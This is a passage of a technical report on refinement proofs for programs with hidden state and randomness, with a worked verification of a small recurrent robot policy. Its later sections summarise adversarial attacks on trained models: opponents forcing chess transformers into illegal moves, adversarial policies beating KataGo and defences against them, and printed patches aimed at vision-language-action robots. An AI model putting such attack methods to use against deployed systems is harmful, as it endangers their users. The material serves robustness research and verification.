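*A Kantorovich-Monadic Powerdomain for Information Hiding, with Probability and Nondeterminism* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2012) describes an earlier model that runs forwards instead. It records every belief the resolver might end up with and the probability of each. The paper's example is a version of the Monty Hall game in which a prize is behind curtain 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. The contestant, who plays the part of the resolver, picks a curtain. The host then opens a different one that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may switch. A contestant who starts with the most likely curtain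 wins with probability 0.6 at best. One who starts with curtain 0 and always switches wins with probability 0.9, because whenever the prize is behind curtain 1 or 2, the host has to open the other one, which leaves the prize curtain as the one to switch to. So a resolver may make a choice because of what it will learn as a result. Chen and colleagues reversed the model's direction because the conditions for a simulation were cumbersome to state in the forward version.

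### The two theorems

Both theorems start from a translation rep that satisfies the classical conditions for initialisation, operations and finalisation, and both add requirements on rep itself. If rep is a program in Kuifje⊓, the extra requirements are easy to check:

- A forward simulation proves data refinement if rep contains no print, if or while.
- A backward simulation proves data refinement if rep contains no free choice.

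A forward translation may therefore not leak, and a backward translation may not make choices that exploit leaked information.

Chen and colleagues state the theorems more generally, for translations that are mathematical functions on loss functions and need not correspond to any program. Here rep(E) is the result of carrying E back through the translation. Both theorems require rep to be partial, Scott-continuous and a correlation transformer. The forward theorem also requires rep to be superlinear and to preserve meets, while the backward theorem requires it to be linear.

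The meet of two loss functions, E₁ ⊓ E₂, lets the resolver choose between them. A translation preserves meets if rep(E₁ ⊓ E₂) = rep(E₁) ⊓ rep(E₂). On the left the resolver chooses after the translation has run, and on the right it chooses before. The two sides are equal if the resolver learns nothing from the translation that could improve its choice.

A sum E₁ + E₂ arises when the resolver finds out which of two cases it is in. In rep(E₁ + E₂) it finds out after the translation, and in rep(E₁) + rep(E₂) it finds out before. Finding out earlier can never hurt the resolver, so the guarantee can only stay the same or fall, which gives rep(E₁ + E₂) ≥ rep(E₁) + rep(E₂). The map rep is superlinear if it satisfies this inequality and multiplying E by a number multiplies rep(E) by the same number. It is linear if, in addition, the two sides of the inequality are always equal. Finding out earlier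 then doesn't help the resolver, because the translation leaves it no choice in which to use the information.

A translation must be *partial*, meaning that if a scoring is 1 everywhere, its translation is at most 1 everywhere. A translation may lose probability by aborting, but it may not create any.

The translation must be *Scott-continuous*, meaning that if a sequence of loss functions increases towards a limit, their translations increase towards the translation of that limit. This condition lets a fact about every finite unrolling of a loop carry over to the loop itself.

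The translation rep must be a *correlation transformer*, meaning that it works in the same way whatever unrelated variables are present. There must be a version of rep for every collection of extra variables, and a hidden assignment or an assertion on those variables must have the same effect whether it comes before or after the translation. This matters because the caller may hold a variable that is correlated with the private state, such as a copy of an earlier output, and a translation that disturbed the correlation would be useless inside a larger program.

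Every program in Kuifje⊓ is superlinear, partial, Scott-continuous and a correlation transformer. The only remaining requirements are that a forward translation preserves meets and a backward one is linear, and the two bans on instructions ensure both.

The classical proof broke down at the caller's own code, where rep has to change places with a piece of program P. The new conditions repair this step for each kind of code that P might be:

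| Caller's code P | Forward: P ; rep ⊑ rep ; P | Backward: rep ; P ⊑ P ; rep |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assignment, including a coin flip | holds with equality, because rep is a correlation transformer | holds with equality, for the same reason |
| print or if | always holds, because learning earlier can only help the resolver | holds if rep contains no choices that could use the information |
| Free choice | holds if rep leaks nothing that could inform the choice | always holds, because choosing later can only help the resolver |
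| while | follows by continuity | follows by continuity |

A coin flip can be reordered with a nondeterministic choice only if its result is hidden, because otherwise the resolver could use the result in making the choice. A choice still cannot be reordered with a statement that leaks hidden state. In "print y ; x := 0 ⊓ 1", the resolver can use y in choosing x, but in "x := 0 ⊓ 1 ; print y" it must choose x before y is printed.

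### Two proofs of false statements

Chen and colleagues show that neither restriction can be dropped. For each one, they give a translation that violates it and passes all three classical checks, even though the refinement it is meant to prove is false.

The forward example has a hidden shared variable s and a private bit b:

| Part of the datatype | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
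| Initialisation | b := coin | b := coin |
| Operation | s := b | s := b ; print b |
| Finalisation | print b ; discard b | discard b |

The specification reveals b only at the end, but the implementation reveals b as soon as the caller uses it, so an observer can learn b while there is still time to act on it.

Take rep = print b. The initialisation condition is

b := coin ; print b ⊑ b := coin,

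which holds because it only removes a leak. For the operation, the condition is

s := b ; print b ⊑ print b ; s := b ; print b,

which holds because printing b twice reveals no more than printing it once. In the finalisation condition, both sides are "print b ; discard b". The leak in rep has masked the extra leak in the implementation.

Consider a caller that runs the operation once and then either flips s or leaves it alone, by free choice. With the specification, the resolver must decide without knowing s, which is a fair random bit, so s ends up as 0 with probability 1/2 whatever it decides. With the implementation, the resolver has seen b and therefore knows s. It can flip s exactly when s is 0, which reduces that probability to 0. The proof breaks at the caller's free choice, because rep would have to move ahead of the choice, which could then depend on rep's result.

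The backward example reuses the junction robot, with a bit in place of each turn. The specification chooses its next output s before the call, while the implementation chooses it during the call. The translation b := 0 ⊓ 1, where b is the private bit, again passes all three checks.

The refinement fails for a caller with a hidden variable a, set by a fair coin flip. The caller prints a, calls the operation, and then replaces a with a xor s, which is 0 if a and s are equal and 1 if they differ. With the specification, the resolver has to choose the output before it sees a, so a and s are equal with probability 1/2. With the implementation, it chooses after seeing a and can always make them differ, so the probability that a ends up as 0 falls from 1/2 to 0. The junction robot's backward proof therefore fails even though the coin is hidden, because the caller can reveal the coin after the choice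 in the specification but before the choice in the implementation.

Both examples matter because a person or a tool would normally carry out only the three checks. A program that searched for any rep passing them would accept these two.

### The cached bit again

The cached generator passes under the new rules. Its translation, b := coin, contains no print, if or while, so the forward theorem applies once the three conditions hold. The initialisation and finalisation conditions are immediate, as they were in the classical attempt. For the operation, take any scoring e(s, b) of the states after it. Working back through the specification's side, s := coin ; b := coin, gives the average

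¼ · [e(0, 0) + e(0, 1) + e(1, 0) + e(1, 1)].

The implementation is b := coin ; s := b ; b := coin. Its last assignment turns e(s, b) into ½ · [e(s, 0) + e(s, 1)], and s := b turns that into ½ · [e(b, 0) + e(b, 1)]. The first coin flip then averages over the two values of b, which gives the same four terms. If e also depends on the caller's variables, the same calculation holds for each of their values. Neither side contains a leak or a choice, so we can carry a loss function back one scoring at a time, and the two sides agree on every scoring. The guard robot may therefore flip its coins in advance, as long as nothing leaks them.

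All three conditions hold with equality, so the same rep is also a backward simulation in the opposite direction. Because rep makes no free choices, the backward theorem shows that the plain generator refines the cached one, so the two are equivalent.

Chen and colleagues know of no backward simulation that shows that the cached generator refines the plain one. The plain generator has no private state, so the obvious translation just discards b. The operation condition would then be

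discard b ; s := coin ⊑ s := b ; b := coin ; discard b.

On the right, s receives the old value of b. If b were certain to be 1, s would be too, and the guarantee that s is a fair bit would fail. In a real run, the old b is always an unseen fair coin flip, but a backward condition has to hold from every private state, including those that never occur. A forward simulation avoids this problem because rep supplies b as a fresh coin flip.

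A similar calculation works for a robot that stores several coin flips and adds a new one after each use, but not for a pseudorandom generator with a short seed. If a caller asks for more bits than the seed contains, the generator can produce only some of the possible sequences, whereas the specification makes all of them equally likely. Refinement in this theory is exact, regardless of how hard the difference is to detect, so it fails here even if the generator is good enough for cryptography.

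### A search that leaks through its running time

Chen and colleagues also use their calculus to find a leak that a programmer could easily miss. The specification is an encrypted database that leaks nothing. It stores an array of N items, and its only operation sets a hidden variable r to record whether an item x is in the array.

One implementation searches the array from the start and stops when it finds x. The number of loop iterations is visible, so it reveals the position of x to the resolver. To prevent this timing attack, a programmer might start the search at a random hidden position and wrap around at the end.

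Suppose that the array is either (a, b, c, a) or (a, b, a, c), with probability 1/2 each. The caller searches for a, and the resolver then guesses whether c is in the third or the fourth place. With the specification, the search reveals nothing and the guess is wrong with probability 1/2. With the random starting position, the number of items that the loop passes over before it finds an a has the following joint probabilities with the two arrays:

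| Items passed over | Array is (a, b, c, a) | Array is (a, b, a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0 |

The resolver sees the row and guesses the likelier array, so it is wrong with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 0 = 3/8. This is below the guaranteed 1/2, so the randomised search does not refine the specification. The distance between the two copies of a still affects how long the search takes, even with a random start. If the item occurred only once, the random start would hide its position, because every number of steps from 0 to 3 would be equally likely.

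Chen and colleagues propose to repair the specification by leaving its behaviour undefined for arrays with repeated items. The running time then no longer depends on where x is. But it still seems to reveal whether x is in the array, which the specification keeps hidden, because the loop runs through all N items only if x is missing. A search that always runs through the whole array and updates r by hidden assignments avoids both leaks.

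### One resolver for everyone

A single resolver makes every free choice and sees every leak, so the theory cannot model a true programmer's choice. It is also too restrictive for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data, so each knows something different. Chen and colleagues suggest that a theory with several resolvers, each with its own knowledge, may be necessary.

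A single resolver knows everything that any real attacker could know, so guarantees calculated within the theory are cautious. If a robot catches the intruder with probability 0.2 against a resolver that hears every leak, it does at least as well against an intruder who hears only some of them. But the definitions imply that this caution does not extend to refinement. Suppose the specification sends b to an engineer's private log and the implementation sends it to a public channel. In Kuifje⊓ both are "print b", so the implementation refines the specification. Yet an intruder who can read only the public channel gets caught half the time under the specification and never under the implementation. Refinement does not rule out this loss because the theory assumes that the intruder already sees b under the specification. Anyone who uses these rules for a system with several observers has to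 check separately that each leak goes to the same people in the implementation as in the specification.

Because all variables are hidden, a programmer has to model a visible variable by printing it. A programmer can convert an ordinary, fully visible program by printing the whole state before and after every statement, but the conversion either misses some valid refinements or no longer treats skip as doing nothing. Chen and colleagues plan to add proper visible variables.

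The theory also assumes discrete state spaces. A network running on a computer fits this assumption because floating-point numbers are discrete, but the usual mathematical description of a network, with real-valued memory and noise from a continuous distribution, does not.

Nobody has proved that the two rules are complete together, as the classical ones are. It is unclear how to carry out the constructions behind the classical result while keeping the new conditions on rep. Forward simulation alone is incomplete even without probability, and Chen and colleagues suspect, because of the cached bit, that backward simulation alone is incomplete too. Failing to find a simulation is therefore not evidence of a safety problem. It is also hard to show that general translations that do not come from a program are correlation transformers, so in practice it is best to write rep as a program.

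### Refinement when the adversary sees the whole memory

*Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) describes Foxtrot, a proof system for a related problem. Foxtrot is designed for programs that combine random choice, private memory and several threads running at once. It is a separation logic, so its rules track which part of a program owns which piece of memory. As in data refinement, the relation it proves must hold in every surrounding program.

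A scheduler makes the only open choices in Foxtrot. At each step it picks which thread runs next, based on the full state of the program, including private memory. In the terms used here, private state in Foxtrot is encapsulated but not hidden.

By Foxtrot's definition, the cached generator does not refine the plain one. Suppose a caller lets two threads race to write x, so that the scheduler determines its value. The caller then asks for a random bit, stops if the bit differs from x, and otherwise runs forever. No scheduler can make this program stop with probability above 1/2 when it uses the plain generator. But with the cached generator, the scheduler can read b and choose x to differ from it, so the program stops every time.

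One rule that Li and colleagues had to give up runs into the same obstacle. In earlier logics for sequential programs, the person writing a proof can draw a program's random values ahead of time and store them on an imaginary tape, which makes it possible to match several draws in one program with a single draw in another. Foxtrot allows this for the implementation but not for the specification, where Li and colleagues prove it would be unsound because a scheduler could base its decisions on random results that do not exist yet. The sequential logics avoid the problem because their programs have no choices for a scheduler to make.

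Foxtrot also compares different quantities. One program refines another if substituting it for the other in any surrounding program does not raise the highest probability of stopping that any scheduler can achieve. This can be used to prove safety, because the surrounding program can be written to stop only when something bad happens. Refinement then ensures that the worst-case probability of the bad event does not increase. Foxtrot cannot show in the same way that something good will happen against every scheduler, and Li and colleagues leave that for future work. Refinement does preserve such guarantees in the theory of Chen and colleagues, because a run that never ends scores zero.

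For programs whose secrets do not matter, Foxtrot is much further developed. Li and colleagues used it to verify the function that generates uniform random numbers in Sodium, a widely available cryptography library, and showed that the function stays correct when other threads are running. They also verified a version of von Neumann's method for getting fair coin flips from a biased coin. The program flips the coin twice, starts again if the results agree, and otherwise returns the first result. An adversary in another thread can keep changing the bias, but the program reads the bias only once for each pair of flips, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads remain equally likely. The Rocq proof assistant has checked all of their results, including the soundness of the logic.

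## A small recurrent policy checked step by step

The forward rule is easiest to follow on a policy small enough to check by hand. The example below applies Chen and colleagues' definitions and theorems to such a policy. Their paper does not discuss neural networks, and neither the example nor its checks come from it.

At each step, a delivery robot receives a reading o, which is 1 for a warning and 0 otherwise, and takes an action a, either "stop" or "go". The safety rule requires the robot to stop for three steps after a warning, including the step when the warning arrives. The specification tracks this with a counter k. A warning sets k to 3, and any other reading lowers it by 1, but never below 0. The robot must stop if the new k is above 0, and may stop or go if it is 0.

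The memory of the policy is a single number h, which starts at 0. At each step the policy computes

x = max(0.9h, o).

If x is at least 0.5, it becomes the new h. Otherwise the new h is 0. The robot stops if the new h is above 0. A warning therefore sets h to 1, and the value then shrinks by a tenth at each step until it would fall below 0.5, at which point h becomes 0.

This is a tiny recurrent network that can be built from three standard ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), and a final comparison. The maximum needs one unit, because max(0.9h, o) = o + ReLU(0.9h − o). The cut at 0.5 needs the other two. ReLU units can only build continuous functions, so they can't reproduce the jump for every x, but they only need to match the cut at the nine values x takes when starting from h = 0: 0, about 0.478, and seven values from about 0.531 to 1. On all nine, the cut equals 10.6·ReLU(x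 − 0.48) − 9.6·ReLU(x − 0.53).

### What the specification has to reveal

The action a is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go". The obvious way to say that the robot may do either is a := 0 ⊓ 1, but if the reading o is hidden, this permits only policies that ignore o, such as always stopping or flipping a coin. The simplest policy that reacts to the reading is a := o, which stops exactly when there is a warning. It fails in the same way as copying the secret bit did earlier: for a fair o, the specification guarantees that a differs from o with probability 1/2, and the policy lowers that to 0. The policy a := 1 − o also fails, because it lowers the probability that a equals o to 0.

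The theory forbids this kind of replacement by design, as Morgan (2007) intended in *The Shadow Knows*. That is right when the value is a secret, but wrong when it is a sensor reading that the policy exists to respond to. Morgan also gives a test that suggests a remedy. If the adversary has access to a value, then replacing a free choice with a copy of that value should be a valid refinement. The specification therefore has to give the resolver access to whatever the policy may use. McIver and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about datatypes that flip coins, whose interface must specify how information flows as well as what the operations compute.

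Here the policy may use the current reading and the past ones, so the specification reveals o and k:

| Part of the datatype | Specification | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private state | counter k, from 0 to 3 | policy memory h |
| Initialisation | k := 0 | h := 0 |
| Operation "act" | print o; print k; k := 3 if o = 1, otherwise max(k − 1, 0); if k > 0 then a := stop else a := stop ⊓ go | h := cut(max(0.9h, o)); a := stop if h > 0, otherwise go |
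| Finalisation | discard k | discard h |

The policy's two assignments are hidden, and neither is an if-statement. The if-statement in the specification leaks whether the new k is above 0, but the resolver can already work that out after the two prints. Without the prints, this leak would not be enough for some policies that the rule should permit. For example, a robot might reasonably wait longer after three warnings in a row than after a warning, a quiet step and another warning, but k stays above 0 for five steps in both cases, so the if-statement leaks the same information.

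The specification prints k before updating it because the forward check covers a single call and must succeed for any prior distribution the resolver has over k. Suppose o is 0 and k is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The new k is 0 in both cases, so printing it after the update would not reveal the old value to the resolver. The policy, however, behaves differently in the two cases. If k was 1 and h was 0.81, h becomes 0.729 and the robot stops. If k and h were both 0, the robot goes. Although k is encapsulated, a caller can work out its old value from the readings it supplied, and so can check whether the robot goes exactly when k was 1. With the late print, the specification guarantees a probability of 1/2 for this outcome, but the policy gives 0.

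### The price of revealing it

There is only one resolver, so anything the specification reveals for the policy's use also reaches every adversary in the environment. Suppose the warnings come from a concealed motion sensor and a thief tries to guess its latest reading o, which is a fair coin flip. The policy prints nothing, so if the thief cannot see the robot, the guess is wrong with probability 1/2. But an analyst who works from the specification has to assume that the thief knows o, and so can prove only that the guess is wrong with probability at least 0. The specification also permits a policy that broadcasts its readings, because the resolver already has them.

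The leak matters only if the environment contains an adversary that can't already see whatever sets off the sensor. If people and obstacles simply move by fixed probabilities, nobody can exploit the leak and the analyst loses nothing.

There is a way to avoid the leak, which is to offer a choice between rules instead of a choice between actions. For a policy without memory, the specification would be

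a := 0 ⊓ a := 1 ⊓ a := o ⊓ a := 1 − o.

The resolver picks one of the four rules without seeing o, and a := o refines the choice between them because it is one of the options. The resolver still learns o if the caller reveals the action, since it knows which rule it picked. In an example of Morgan's, v is a visible variable and h is a secret bit. A free choice between v := h and v := 1 − h reveals h to anyone who sees v and knows which assignment ran. A robot whose actions are hidden does not reveal its readings this way.

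The stopping rule needs a longer counter for this, because a warning affects the policy for seven steps and a counter that starts at 3 runs out sooner. Let n be a counter that a warning sets to 7, with stopping compulsory while n is 5 or more, and let the resolver choose blindly among the 32 functions from n to an action that respect this. The policy is the function that stops whenever n is above 0. Each value of n corresponds to exactly one value of h, and the three conditions hold without any print. However, whoever writes the specification must know in advance how long the policy's memory lasts. Changing 0.9 to 0.95 would make the policy stop for 14 steps and require a new counter, whereas the specification that prints o and k could stay the same.

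### The translation and its three checks

The translation program rep turns k into h:

| k | h |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | free choice among 0.729, 0.6561, 0.59049, 0.531441 and 0 |

The last row needs a choice because the specification stops counting at 0 while the policy's memory keeps fading. The program rep uses a table lookup because the forward rule bans a series of if-statements, one for each k, which would leak k. It picks a number j from 1 to 5 by free choice and then runs the hidden assignment h := r(k, j), where r(k, j) is the j-th entry in the row for k, or the only entry if the row has just one.

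The initialisation condition is I ; rep ⊑ I′. The specification sets k to 0, and rep then permits any of five values of h. The policy sets h to 0, which is one of them, so the condition holds because removing options is always a refinement.

*The operation.* The condition is OP ; rep ⊑ rep ; OP′. If o is 1, the new k is 3. Since h is never above 1, 0.9h is at most 0.9, so the new h is 1 whatever it was before. The robot stops, as it must, and the table pairs 3 with 1. If o is 0, the cases are:

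| k before | h before | New k | New h | Action | Does the specification permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | stop | yes, required |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | stop | yes, required |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.729 | stop | yes, optional |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.6561 | stop | yes, optional |
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.59049 | stop | yes, optional |
| 0 | 0.59049 | 0 | 0.531441 | stop | yes, optional |
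| 0 | 0.531441 | 0 | 0 (0.4782969 before the cut) | go | yes, optional |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | go | yes, optional |

In every row the new h is one that rep allows for the new k.

That settles which results are possible, but refinement between hidden programs also depends on what the resolver knows when it chooses. On the policy's side, rep runs first, so the resolver picks j without learning anything about o or k, and the rest follows mechanically. On the specification's side, the resolver sees o and k first, then picks an action and a value of h separately for each combination. It can therefore decide on a j, work out from o and k what the policy would have done, and choose the same action and h. Every loss function in the policy's set is therefore also in the specification's set, so the minimum over the specification's set can't be higher. Without the two prints, the resolver would have to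 make one choice for all combinations of o and k, and this argument would fail.

The finalisation condition is F ⊑ rep ; F′. It holds because picking a value of h and then discarding it has the same effect as discarding k.

Since rep contains no print, if or while, the forward theorem applies, and the policy refines the specification in every surrounding program, at least in exact arithmetic. The sixteen cases, two readings for each of eight pairs of k and h, cover every sequence of readings of any length.

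The counter is now enough to analyse an environment, without reference to 0.9 or ReLU. Suppose a warning means that a person has stepped into the aisle, and that with probability 0.98 the person is clear again within three steps. Whatever the resolver does, a robot that obeys the specification waits long enough with probability at least 0.98, so the network does too. The network's true probability may well be higher, because it waits for seven steps.

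The eight pairs form what *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) calls an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A system is safe if no bad state satisfies the invariant. Here a state is bad if k is above 0 and h is 0, meaning the robot goes when it should have stopped.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether any feasible memory value, combined with the current observation, leads the network to an action that violates a desired behaviour. This policy has only eight feasible memory values, so they could all be listed, but the stopping rule cannot be stated in terms of h and o alone. Whether "go" is allowed on a quiet step depends on how long ago the last warning was, which the counter k records.

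### Revealing the readings alone

Only the forward check needs the specification to print k. In a real run, the resolver can compute k even if it isn't printed, because the counter starts at 0 and the specification prints every reading.

The backward theorem turns this into a proof. Take two versions of the specification, one that prints only o and one that prints both o and k, and let rep be the program "print k". A backward translation may leak as long as it makes no free choice, so this one is allowed. The conditions are:

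- Initialisation: k := 0 ⊑ k := 0 ; print k. This holds because printing a known constant reveals nothing.
- Operation: print k followed by the version that prints only o has to be refined by the version that prints both, followed by print k. In both programs the resolver knows o and the old k before it chooses an action. The extra print at the end gives it only the new k, which it can already calculate.
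- Finalisation: print k ; discard k ⊑ discard k. This removes a leak.

So the version that prints both k and o refines the version that prints only o. The policy refines the version that prints both, and refinement is transitive, so the policy also refines the version that prints only o. In this example, revealing k adds no information beyond what o already reveals. It would if the counter depended on something the readings do not determine, such as a private coin flip.

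### Changing the decay

If 0.7 replaces 0.9, h is 1 after a warning, then 0.7, and then 0.49, which is below the cut and becomes 0. The robot goes at the third step, while k is still 1. The check fails at the row for k = 2, where the specification requires "stop".

A check can fail because of a bad translation even when the policy is correct. If rep had paired k = 0 only with h = 0, the original policy would also have failed, at the step from 0.81 to 0.729. With the decay at 0.7, no translation would make the check pass, because the refinement is false. A caller that supplies the readings 1, 0, 0 sees the robot go at the third step with probability 1, while under the specification that probability is 0.

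At 0.71 the policy passes. The third value is now 0.71² = 0.5041, just above the cut, and the fourth is about 0.358, which becomes 0. The translation maps 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.71, 0.5041 and 0. It is simpler than before and involves no free choice. This robot stops for exactly as long as the rule requires.

| Decay | h after a warning, step by step | Steps stopped | Refines the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
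| 0.7 | 1, 0.7, 0 | 2 | no |
| 0.71 | 1, 0.71, 0.5041, 0 | 3 | yes |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, and so on to 0.531441, 0 | 7 | yes |
| 0.95 | 1, 0.95, 0.9025, and so on to about 0.513, 0 | 14 | yes |

For decays between 0 and 1, the policy refines the specification exactly when the square of the decay is at least 0.5, so the boundary is about 0.70711. If training had ended at 0.707 instead of 0.71, the third value would have been 0.499849 and the robot would have moved off a step early. The proof for 0.71 is still as complete as the proof for 0.9, because refinement either holds or doesn't. An engineer can't tell from the result that the third value exceeds 0.5 by 0.31 when the decay is 0.9 but by only 0.0041 when it is 0.71.

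### A policy that draws its random numbers late

So far, we have needed the backward rule only to trim the specification, not to check the policy itself. We would also need it for the policy if the specification made a random choice and the policy made the same choice later.

Suppose the designers want the robot's restart to be hard to predict, so they specify that after a warning it stops for three or four steps, with probability 1/2 each. The specification flips a coin when the warning arrives and sets k to 3 or 4. It then counts k down, and the robot stops while k is above 0 and goes when k is 0. The policy delays the coin flip until the result matters. A warning sets its memory c to 4, and quiet steps take c to 3 and then to 2. The next quiet step flips a fair coin to set c to 1 or 0, and from 1 it falls to 0. The robot stops while c is above 0. Both programs use only hidden assignments.

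No forward simulation can prove this refinement. Just after a warning, when k = 3, the specification guarantees that the robot will stop for two more steps and then go if no more warnings come. The translation would have to supply a value of c that guarantees the same behavior, but no value does. The behavior has probability 1/2 from c = 4 or c = 3 and never happens from the other values.

A backward simulation starts from c and supplies k:

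| c | k |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 or 3, with probability 1/2 each |
| 3 | 3 or 2, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | 2 or 1, with probability 1/2 each |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The condition for the operation, rep ; OP ⊑ OP′ ; rep, holds with equality in every case. After a warning, both sides have the robot stopped and k equally likely to be 4 or 3. From c = 4 on a quiet step, the specification's side lowers k from 4 or 3 to 3 or 2, and the policy's side moves to c = 3, which the table translates into 3 or 2. The case c = 3 works the same way. From c = 2, the specification's side lowers k from 2 or 1 to 1 or 0, so the robot stops with k = 1 or goes with k = 0. The policy's side flips its coin and reaches the same two outcomes with the same probabilities. The remaining cases involve no chance, and the conditions for initialisation and finalisation are immediate. Because the translation flips coins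 but makes no free choice, the backward theorem applies.

This is the random bit generator of Chen and colleagues with the roles reversed, since here the specification stores its random value early. Other proof methods also have to match random draws across two programs, and they often use probabilistic couplings to do so. *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) describes these couplings as the foundation of many logics for comparing such programs.

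A translation without free choice has to give exact probabilities, and a trained network will rarely produce exactly 1/2. If the policy stops for the fourth step with probability 0.501, it goes with probability 0.499, which is less than the specification guarantees, so the refinement is false. The specification therefore has to include the tolerance. For example, it could let the resolver choose between two biased coins when the warning arrives, one giving four steps with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. Any probability between these is a mixture of the two, so the specification permits it. The translation then uses 0.501 in place of 1/2 and still involves no free choice.

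A specification that makes a free choice early causes more trouble. Suppose it sets k := 3 ⊓ 4 at the warning. A network that always stops for four steps refines this, with a translation that involves neither choice nor chance. Now suppose the network checks a camera on the fourth step and goes if the aisle looks clear. The specification allows every run of this network, but the natural translation of c = 4, "k is 4 or 3, whichever turns out to be right", is a free choice, which the backward rule bans. The ban is needed because the network can break a guarantee that the specification makes. If the aisle clears by a coin flip after the warning, the specification guarantees that the robot's restart matches the state of the aisle with probability exactly 1/2, because its resolver must choose k before the flip. A caller that depends on the two being unrelated could fail when it uses the network.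 If the designers never meant to promise that, they should move the free choice to the moment of action, as in the original stopping rule, and reveal the camera's reading before it.

The backward translation also cannot depend on the action, because actions are shared state. This matters for networks that sample an action from their output and do not feed the result back into their memory. Suppose the late-drawing policy flipped its coin for the fourth action and then set c to 0 whatever the result. The specification's k would be 1 if the robot had stopped and 0 if it had gone, so c = 0 would not determine k. The check would fail even though no caller could notice any difference in behaviour. A two-stage proof avoids this problem. The backward simulation above shows that the policy that stores the result of its coin flip refines the specification. A forward simulation then shows that the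 policy that discards the result refines the one that stores it. This simulation maps both c = 1 and c = 0 to 0 and leaves the other values unchanged.

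## Whether the guarantee can hold for every input and every surrounding program

For the stopping robot, sixteen cases covered every possible sequence of readings. A proof for a larger network must also cover every sequence, because a surrounding program can write any values into o, in any order. For a deterministic policy, one bad sequence is enough to make refinement fail, as the readings 1, 0, 0 did for the robot with a decay of 0.7. This is true even if the sequence is rare in practice or no one has found it.

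### What a low failure rate leaves open

Training and testing both use samples from some distribution of situations. If an engineer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for trials drawn in the same way.

Suppose a flawed version of the stopping robot ignores the tenth consecutive warning. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a warning, the chance that ten given steps all have warnings is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Ordinary testing will not find the flaw, but a person who waves at the sensor for ten steps triggers it every time.

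The distribution can also shift without an attacker. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy's actions influence which situations come next. Retraining the policy therefore changes the distribution that earlier tests relied on.

### Opponents who play by the rules

Chess provides a direct test of a rule about actions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. In this report's terms, the specification stores the board and permits any legal move, and the opponent is the surrounding program. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of moves from six collections of games, using four training objectives. On test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

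Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play 1,000 games against an opponent that made only legal moves. At each turn, the opponent picked the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these games, and in 67% even when the opponent moved at random. Against the first opponent, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in just under 40% of games that started with moves from its training data, and in 86% of games that started with 60 random legal moves.

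Many of the models also became extremely unreliable in games longer than 150 moves, the maximum in the training data. A simulation proof must cover histories of every length, so the proof would fail for any such model.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the position of the pieces from the network's internal values. A simulation proof could use such a probe to translate between policy memory and abstract state. The proof would also have to show that the network's actions are consistent with the abstract state, which an accurate probe does not establish. In their experiment, the network's moves depended little on what the probe read. For one model trained on human games, about 98% of the illegal moves forced by an attack on the probe were also illegal on the board that the probe reported.

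Go has a longer record of attacks and defences. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They won by exploiting its blind spots, without playing well. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluates as safe and then loses. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacker loses to human amateurs.

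Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. For each one they trained new attackers, which could query the defended network but not read its weights.

| Defence | Result against the original attacker | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Add hand-written ring positions to the training games | never lost | lost 92% of games to a fine-tuned version of the original |
| Alternate between training an attacker and training the defender, nine times | largely robust | lost 81% to an attacker trained with under 5% of the defender's computation |
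| Replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer | lost 2.5% | lost 78% to a fine-tuned version of the original |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. But a different attacker still won 42% of games when the same defender used 65,536 search steps per move, far more than the defender needs for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that attackers that adapt remain an unsolved problem.

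Later results fit that pattern. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% over 720 games, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's developer says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because there are too many corner cases to cover with examples.

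Losing at Go doesn't break a rule about any single action, so the Go results are less direct evidence about refinement than the chess results. Both show that good average performance is poor evidence of refinement, even in games with exact rules and few possible inputs at each turn. They don't show that a trained network can never refine a demanding specification, but the stopping robot refines only a small one.

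### Robots and printed patches

Robots with cameras accept far more possible inputs than a game program. Recent attacks target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker puts a printed pattern or a specially designed object where the camera will see it.

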